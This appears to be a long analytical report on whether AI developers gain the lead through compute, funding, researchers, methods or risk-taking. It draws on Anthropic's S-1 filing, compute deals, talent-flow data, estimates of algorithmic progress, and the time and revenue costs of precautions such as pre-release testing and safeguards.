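| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 3 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 5 | No |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 9 | No |

The three developers with the most compute are the three that have held first place. If compute were unrelated to leadership, this match would still occur one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five. The compute ranges also overlap, so Meta may have had more than Anthropic. And the match doesn't show whether compute led to first place or first place led to compute, since a company with the best model can more easily pay for chips.

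Among those three, compute explains much less. If capability followed compute month for month, Anthropic's three-month lag would leave it almost four ECI points behind. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Anthropic led 167 to 164 on software engineering. By November the two companies' newest models were level on the main index.

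Part of the explanation is that OpenAI has far more users to serve, about a billion. It split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute bill on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Applying those shares to the stocks in the table leaves OpenAI with about 870,000 H100 equivalents for building models, only 10% more than Anthropic's roughly 790,000. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different periods, but it makes the close scores less surprising.

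### Chips without a lead

xAI, now part of SpaceX, looks like proof that compute is not enough. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked its Colossus 2 site in Memphis as the largest AI data centre in operation. Grok 4, the largest known training run, cost around $500 million. Yet xAI never reached first place on the index in the period the table covers.

Despite having one very large data centre, xAI had only about 35% of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025, the least of the five, so compute alone would predict its place behind the leaders. Grok 4 is the better counterexample, because its training run was the biggest on record and it still did not lead.

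xAI has also begun renting its chips to a rival. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that Anthropic would take the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was about half of the compute xAI had been using at the end of 2025. By October the agreements had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once xAI delivers the full capacity.

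A company that expected more compute to make it the leader would be reluctant to rent so much of it to a competitor. However, xAI may be keeping its newest chips for itself, since it planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice from early 2027, but for now the chips have gone to the company with more customers to serve with them.

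Meta is a better test of whether compute is enough to lead. At the end of 2025 it owned about 10% of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented. Roughly half of that ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, but the rest put its AI lab among the five developers with the most compute. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI compute at the time, to train frontier models, including Llama 4.

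Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed. Epoch AI notes that the largest, Behemoth, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat rivals' best models on benchmarks. Most of the leading models at the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta evidently thought it lacked researchers as well as chips. It then signed cloud deals reportedly worth about $47 billion with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, and offered researchers very high pay to join.

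Google's large stock of chips has not given Google DeepMind an easy lead. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, several times what any AI lab uses. But Google DeepMind can use only part of it, because Google also rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses them for search, advertising and its other products.

### How far a smaller budget goes

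DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that succeeded without large amounts of compute and capital. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, far less than the hundreds of millions that American companies were spending on theirs. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and at OpenAI such work took most of the compute. The figure is evidence that DeepSeek trained efficiently, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a competitive model for $5.6 million.

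Revenue is a fairer measure of the difference in resources. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the frontier in July 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) at cyber tasks, performs at the level closed models reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

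A developer can stay about half a year behind on a fraction of the leaders' income. ChinaTalk estimates that this gap would double without drafting behind the leaders, which suggests that these companies save money partly because American companies have already paid for some of the work. None of them has taken first place yet, and outsiders know too little about their compute to say how much they would need to do so.

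Anthropic is the best evidence that a leader can spend less than its main rival. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, and was ahead at coding for at least part of that year. First place seems to require a lot of compute, but among companies whose compute is within a factor of two or three of each other, something else seems to decide who leads.

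### From revenue to compute and back

The argument that recklessness wins relies on a loop in which revenue from one model pays for the next one's compute. Anthropic's accounts give the clearest public view of this loop. They appear in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public.

In early 2025 Anthropic spent 251% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure, so investors were paying for most of it. The share had fallen to 48% by the second quarter of 2026 but rose to 58% in the third, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute. Only $2.4 billion of that compute spending went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9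 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

The loop is slow because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. The models it can train in late 2026 therefore depend partly on how much growth it expected in mid-2025. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that when Anthropic underestimated demand and outgrew its contracts, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices.

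Investors' money has so far served more as a guarantee than as a source of spending. Zvi notes in his reading of the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Lenders and suppliers will sign much longer contracts with a company that has that much in the bank.

Lenders were willing to finance Anthropic's expansion earlier, too. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan.

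Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders also get their money back first. Another $15.2 billion went to build five data centres, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

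Anthropic could therefore buy compute against future revenue, but it needed suppliers that profit from each sale and are rich enough to back it financially. A small developer that no chip company wants to sponsor probably can't do the same.

The gap in compute spending between OpenAI and Anthropic shrank, although OpenAI's larger budget should have carried it further ahead if speed compounded. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic on compute in 2025. It planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, while Anthropic's spending had reached almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter, which makes the ratio about 1.25. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later, as demand surged for models that write code and carry out long tasks. The loop clearly works, but a product that customers wanted set it off, and it worked for the company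 that started behind.

This could change as chips become scarcer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute, so both could expand without taking chips from anyone else. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total each year, which would give them 80% within five years. Long before then, each new contract would leave less for everyone else, and an early lead in buying would be much harder to overcome. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

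### What Anthropic has promised to spend

In press reports between September and November 2026, totals for Anthropic's compute commitments ranged from $518 billion to $900 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

- **$518 billion.** Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* saw a confidential draft in September. The total covers agreements with six partners: Broadcom, Google, Amazon, xAI, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD. About 80% of it is money Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity, or cannot cancel.
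- **$542 to $567 billion.** Fortune's figure, which UA.News repeats, adds $417 billion of agreements to $125–150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031.
- **$782 to $807 billion.** Tom's Hardware added up every deal that the first public S-1 described in late October, including those Google chips and newer contracts with Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic had left its own total blank.
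- **$895.4 billion.** Anthropic filled in the total on 2 November. It covers all purchase commitments and leases through 2045 but leaves out the Google chips for 2028 to 2031.
- **$900.9 billion.** This is the same total in the amendment of 10 November.

The $895.4 billion figure is the best for the date because Anthropic supplied it and it covers the most contracts. About $213.8 billion is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, which leaves roughly $680 billion firm. Adding the chips that Anthropic left out would raise the $895.4 billion to more than $1 trillion.

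Very little of this is due soon. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, close to Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. About half the total falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by more than half to cover those payments, not counting staff costs.

Anthropic's share sale in November made its next few years easier. The Tech Portal reports that the company priced its shares at $83, above the $70–78 range it had set days earlier. The sale raised $81.3 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders. Anthropic is worth about $1.1 trillion based on the shares that exist now, or $1.5 trillion counting every share it may eventually issue.

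A further $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make AI chips or rent them out, so some of their money will come back to them as sales. Google and Amazon each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic warns in its draft that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors and competitors, and that their incentives may not match its own. A company can lead in capability even when its competitors own most of the computers it uses.

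### Whether investors prefer speed

Risk-taking might help a company lead by attracting money, in which case the two are not entirely separate explanations. If investors prefer the developer that moves fastest, a company that leads because it has more compute would owe part of that lead to its willingness to take risks.

Anthropic's approach to its new shareholders partly fits this suspicion. On Zvi's reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down alone. He also thinks Anthropic plays down in its prospectus both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur interviewed by Observer, says that Anthropic must convince investors that safety is "not a reason for slower growth". Walter's is one outside opinion, but companies write prospectuses to attract buyers,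 so what Anthropic chose to stress is some evidence of what it thinks buyers want.

The contracts create the same pressure, even for a company that doesn't like risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a deal that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its Broadcom leases by issuing notes, a form of debt that may turn into shares. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets. Anthropic also owes most of its compute payments no matter how slowly it releases models. About $8 billion of next year's commitments would come due during a six-week delay like the one it announced in November, though the delay would cost much less than that because Anthropic could still use the chips for other work.

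Shareholders have little power to hurry the company. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes through a single special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Buyers accepted these terms and paid more than the planned price two months after Amodei had publicly called for the industry to slow down. They may have thought that caution would help the business, or they may have doubted that he would act on it, and the share price doesn't show which.

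Investors may also have no reason to consider the worst outcomes when they choose between developers. Zvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will do equally badly. An investor who fears that outcome gains nothing by moving money from a reckless developer to a careful one unless the move makes the disaster less likely, and few investors are big enough to have that effect. This indifference to tail risk has a different effect from a preference for speed. Indifferent investors will fund a careful company that grows quickly as readily as a reckless one, but a careful company that grows slowly will struggle to pay for its chips.

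## What researchers, methods and data add

Developers with plenty of chips can still produce very different models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than a seventh of the compute xAI used for Grok 4, which came out a month earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored almost three points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calls both compute figures speculative, but the gap is so large that GPT-5 would probably still have used less compute even if the estimates were well off. Skipping precautions would have to save a developer a lot of time to outweigh a difference that large.

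### Why equal compute can give unequal models

Engineering explains part of the difference between AI developers. AI chips rarely run at their theoretical top speed, because they sit idle between jobs or wait for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers get 15% to 35% of that speed during pre-training. A team at 35% does 2.3 times as much training on the same chips as a team at 15%. But the range mostly reflects uncertainty about the average, so the real gap between good teams is probably smaller.

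Judgement about which experiments to run may matter more. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to testing ideas, generating training data and training models that never reached customers. If one team picks a useful idea one time in five and another one time in ten, the first needs half as many experiments to make the same progress.

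A wrong conclusion from experiments can also be expensive. The OpenAI researchers who described scaling laws in 2020 worked with small models and misjudged how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Other researchers corrected them in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the better division gave a 3.7-fold saving in compute at 2023's compute levels. They don't know which developers had followed the earlier advice.

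Data is the other large difference. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If the compute needed for the same result fell tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although the two designs look fairly similar. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gain. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts for a score. Ho isn't sure that data explains everything, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on machine-written text and still found very fast progress.

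### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure *algorithmic progress* by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. The measure includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

A common estimate is about six times a year, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which also introduced the method behind the ECI. They fit the equation

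C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute is e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

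Ho and colleagues also give a range of 1 to 50, but it isn't an ordinary confidence interval around six. Each Llama generation gives its own estimate:

| Models used to find k | Yearly saving in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 7–50 |

The range runs from the lowest lower bound of these intervals to the highest upper bound. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result least, but they found no strong reason to drop it.

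Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Bengio and colleagues give 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. Ho's later best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, often long after the first model got there. This catch-up rate matters most to followers, who know the goal is reachable and can copy some of the work.

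Even the lower rates of improvement in methods are high enough to affect who leads. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer with Anthropic's compute could make up the difference with methods two and a half months ahead of OpenAI's. At twofold a year it would need a lead of more than six months, and at fiftyfold only about five weeks. This suggests that a few months' lead in research could offset a larger compute budget, though the calculation assumes all compute goes into training.

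### Whether better methods need more compute

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that good methods depend on computing resources as well as clever people, which makes it harder for a poorer developer to out-think a richer one. They trained small language models, removing one modern technique at a time, and most techniques saved the same modest proportion of compute at any size. The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The older design it replaced needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer is therefore more useful to a developer with more chips.

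Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to 2023's compute levels and attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the corrected scaling advice. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with ample compute more than smaller ones. Ho finds the idea plausible but notes that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments.

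Compute also limits how many ideas researchers can test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether staff can replace chips in AI research. They estimated an elasticity of substitution from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as wages rose relative to the price of compute. An elasticity well above 1 means that extra staff can make up for missing chips, while an elasticity of 0 means that a developer needs the two in fixed proportions.

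Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute and about zero when they counted how many near-frontier experiments the compute could fund. Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that share changed. The two estimates are too far apart for the data to settle the dispute.

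Major inventions have tended to come from the richer companies. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have large amounts of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek has also produced useful techniques, and having fewer resources may push it to try riskier ideas. But richer companies can also hire more easily. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs.

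### Where researchers go

The claim that Anthropic keeps 80% of its staff first appeared in a May 2025 report by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Fortune (2025) described the 80% figure as covering people hired over the last two years, which would be a more recent group.

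SignalFire also found that eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. SignalFire expected some of this, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had many long-serving staff who might be ready to move. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (August 2025) warned that the start-ups' small size and short history make their retention hard to assess.

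Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of them for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in early 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

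A fast-growing company will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff are no more loyal than those elsewhere. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. A company that starts the year with 100 people, grows at Anthropic's rate and hires 22 people for each departure loses about 7. At OpenAI's growth rate and hiring ratio, it loses about 21. The calculation mixes a growth rate over several years with a ratio for one year, but growth alone doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's advantage.

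The number of language model specialists at DeepMind is probably still rising, though Zeki also describes the lab as having a net loss in that area. Zeki says this because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left over the past year and only 15.6% of those who joined. However, DeepMind hired about two people for each departure, so it gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost, even if their share of the lab may be falling.

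Famous researchers who leave to start a rival can raise a lot of money, but so far only Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, has reached the frontier. More recent founders have struggled. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. The chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left for Meta. Fortune (2026) explains that such start-ups cannot match the largest companies' cash pay, and that staff may see their share options as riskier.

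### What Meta's hiring campaign achieved

Meta tested how far money could buy talent. After Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, it set up a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers to leading researchers himself. OODA Loop reports that he approached people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Axios reports that several prized recruits soon left Meta, some for OpenAI.

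The campaign still seems to have helped. In April 2026, about a year after releasing a disappointing model, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 156.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6, which are small leads given that Epoch's error range for Muse Spark alone is 12 points wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the same level only two months earlier.

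Meta was also renting much more compute at the time, so the recruits were not the only reason it caught up. Resources and talent seem to explain the episode better than recklessness does. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Meta caught up by dropping precautions.

### Whether a reputation for caution attracts researchers

Anthropic's recruiting success is the main evidence that caution attracts staff. Over the past year it hired 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind, more than any other company. Amodei refused to match Meta's highest offers because he thought that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues without such offers, and he said employees were staying anyway.

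Money, rather than Anthropic's caution, could explain why researchers moved there from DeepMind. Anthropic's shares were rising quickly in value, and current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that this was one of the attractions. They also mentioned low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race, but Nolan does not list a wish for a more careful employer among their reasons. Meta, which has no comparable reputation for caution, hired 21% of the people who left DeepMind. According to Axios, Amodei has worried about new recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

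SignalFire's older retention figure is better evidence because it covers people who joined when Anthropic had barely begun to sell anything. But DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff from those years. Caution probably helps Anthropic recruit some people, perhaps including some of its best safety researchers, but the data on job moves cannot separate this effect from that of the company's growth.

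The same reputation for safety can also lead to public resignations. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the AI industry on September 8, 2026. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reputation had drawn him there earlier that year. He publicly warned that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he said the risk from current models is low. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a warning of his own.

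These are a few people out of about 5,300, the headcount Zvi found in Anthropic's S-1. Companies that recruit people who fear AI should expect more such resignations, so counting them is a poor way to compare developers' caution. Coxon's departure gave no rival an advantage, because he didn't join one.

Losing the lead in capabilities might drive away more researchers than losing reputation would. Axios reports that top researchers want compute, influence over what their company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, and that some care about which company develops transformative AI first. If so, a developer that lost its lead by taking a precaution could also lose staff, even if they liked the precaution.

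### How methods spread

A developer can't keep better methods to itself for long. Methods used to spread mainly through publication, but companies now withhold more. Nolan cites a 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Researchers who had joined to do open science disliked this, and Zeki's researchers think it may have made DeepMind less attractive. A company that keeps its methods secret may therefore lose some of the people who invent them.

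Staff who move also take knowledge with them, and rivals can often rebuild an idea once they know it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

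*Distillation*, training one model on another model's outputs, can let a developer copy capabilities without knowing how the original developer produced them. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Ho estimates that these exchanges may have provided around 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

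Distilled models perform worse than the originals, especially if they are much smaller. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 62.1%, and a very small one scored 33.8%. Ho guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap in compute several-fold but not close it. He also suggests that leading developers could protect their strongest models from copying by selling them only to selected customers or keeping them in-house. Either precaution might also reduce misuse, although the developer would lose some sales.

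Open weights spread methods most widely, because rivals can study the model itself. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. It also put the average gap at 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which would be about seven months at the frontier's usual rate of progress. The two figures need not match exactly, since progress comes in jumps as new models are released, but the difference is a reason not to treat four months as precise.

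The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, describes three eras of language models, based on scaling, then reasoning, then agents (systems that carry out long tasks). At the start of each era, one leading developer jumps ahead, and others work out what it did and catch up. The lag also varies by subject. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Moonshot released a model ten weeks later that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure cyber capabilities, though, and the 6 to 7 month lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks fits Amodei's range.

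### Why copying makes small delays matter more

When rivals copy quickly, leads shrink, and saving the same amount of time matters more. The two months a developer saves by skipping tests equal a twelfth of a two-year lead but half of a four-month lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the size of the lead limits how many precautions the leader can take without being overtaken, so faster copying lowers that limit.

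But copying also makes it less valuable to be first. If a rival can match a model in four months, the leader has only four months to sell something nobody else has. A reckless developer might take the lead more often but earn less each time. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. A company that keeps its customers after rivals catch up has more reason to hurry than one that loses them.

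A careful developer may also be able to use a less careful rival's discoveries in its next model. This limits how far a delay for testing sets it back, as long as it stays close enough to the frontier to understand what the rival did and has the compute to repeat it.

### When AI systems do the research

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, which could make compute a substitute for some researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available measures of AI's effect on productivity. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic put the figure at about 4 times in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. It also reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many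 lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

All of these figures are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. An outside check also shows an increase, but it covers only one project. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports how often contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would have taken very high effort. They did so on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

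Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better models could produce still better models at an accelerating rate without more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each extra ECI point to make research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think the figure has been rising.

If two developers have equal staff and compute but one is slightly ahead, the model implies that below this threshold the leader's proportional advantage in methods shrinks over time, because new improvements get harder to find faster than its better AI can compensate. Above the threshold, the advantage grows, and a few weeks saved on testing could become a permanent lead. At 9% a point, a developer three points ahead would be about 30% more productive at research than its rival, which would help but would not make its lead permanent.

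Even then, people might remain the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement in AI systems. In its model, greater efficiency produces more AI research from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, more AI labour alone does not remove the need for human researchers. As the human-only share shrinks, hiring the best people should matter less and owning chips should matter more. According to Axios, some researchers already expect this and worry that their bargaining power will not last.

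## How much time and money precautions cost a developer

When rivals can copy a leader's methods within months, a few weeks' delay could matter a lot, so the argument that market leadership rewards risk acceptance depends on how many weeks precautions take. The *safety cost* of a precaution is the time, compute or sales that a developer gives up for it. The cost is negative when the precaution also makes the product better.

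Time is the hardest part to estimate, because developers do many things at once, and a precaution delays a model only if it holds up the step that everything else is waiting for. In a made-up schedule of twelve weeks of pre-training, eight of reinforcement learning and four of testing, two extra weeks of testing at the end would delay the release by two weeks. Spending two weeks writing new tests during pre-training would not delay it, though it would take staff time.

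### Testing before release

Testing a finished model is the clearest example of a precaution that delays a release, so it is tempting to cut. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its reasoning model o3 for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months to check GPT-4 two years earlier.

Shorter testing probably saved OpenAI a few weeks rather than six months. Epoch AI's records date the announcement of o3 to December 2024, almost four months before its release, so OpenAI already had some version of the model to test by then. Those weeks still affected which company led. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for only 16 days when o3 overtook it. If OpenAI had tested its April models for another two months, Google would have led for about eleven weeks.

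Testing matters more when a company can't undo a release. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks because anyone who downloads the weights can keep them (Particle.news, *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*). Moonshot released its own open-weight model, Kimi K2, the same week. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August, about three and a half weeks later.

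OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost a lead because of the delay. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 almost equally, at 140.7 and 140.6. A DeepSeek model from May already had 142.0, so OpenAI's model would probably not have been the strongest open-weight model even if it had arrived on time.

Developers can do some of the checking earlier. Anthropic runs an automated review of its reinforcement learning environments before and during training. This causes no delay as long as the reviewers keep up, but they fell behind in the spring of 2026.

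### Safeguards that refuse paying users

A safeguard that blocks dangerous requests has little effect on how fast a developer trains its next model. It mainly costs the developer sales, because it sometimes blocks harmless requests too.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level of concern. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review a paused action before the model continues, while for customers who use Astra through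 their own software, the task stops.

A monitor that sometimes stops actions by mistake is more likely to interrupt long tasks than short ones. If it wrongly stops one action in every thousand, a task of 10 actions has a 1% chance of being interrupted, while a task of 500 actions has a 39% chance. The newest models are supposed to be good at long tasks, so a monitor that hardly bothers chatbot users could seriously annoy a company that has agents working overnight.

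OpenAI has published no estimate of the sales it loses this way. Anthropic has given a figure for a related cost, that of enforcing its own rules. The Indian Express (2026), citing Anthropic's S-1, reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic keeps earning revenue from these customers while it investigates them.

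Revenue for those nine months was about $33 billion, so the sum is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would probably cost no more than that, because some of the customers broke commercial terms and weren't necessarily dangerous, and Anthropic has been short enough of compute that it could sell the freed capacity to someone else. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, and at that rate losing 6% of revenue sets the company back about two weeks.

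### Security work and staff time

Security has a more direct effect on capability because it takes people away from other work. In early April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its defences were growing more slowly than its exposure to attack. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of pre-training and reinforcement learning, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could go back, and most had done so by early summer.

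Those engineers were under 3% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, though a larger share of its staff in April. Pausing features probably cost Anthropic more than the engineers' salaries. Zvi calls the third quarter's growth disappointing and blames several things, including a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. A spring without new features might have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from the others in these accounts.

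Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft, The Indian Express reports. This kind of delay could be expensive because every later step depends on initial training. But better security also has a commercial benefit, since it helps prevent a rival from stealing the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Some of this spending would therefore make sense even for a developer that didn't care about safety.

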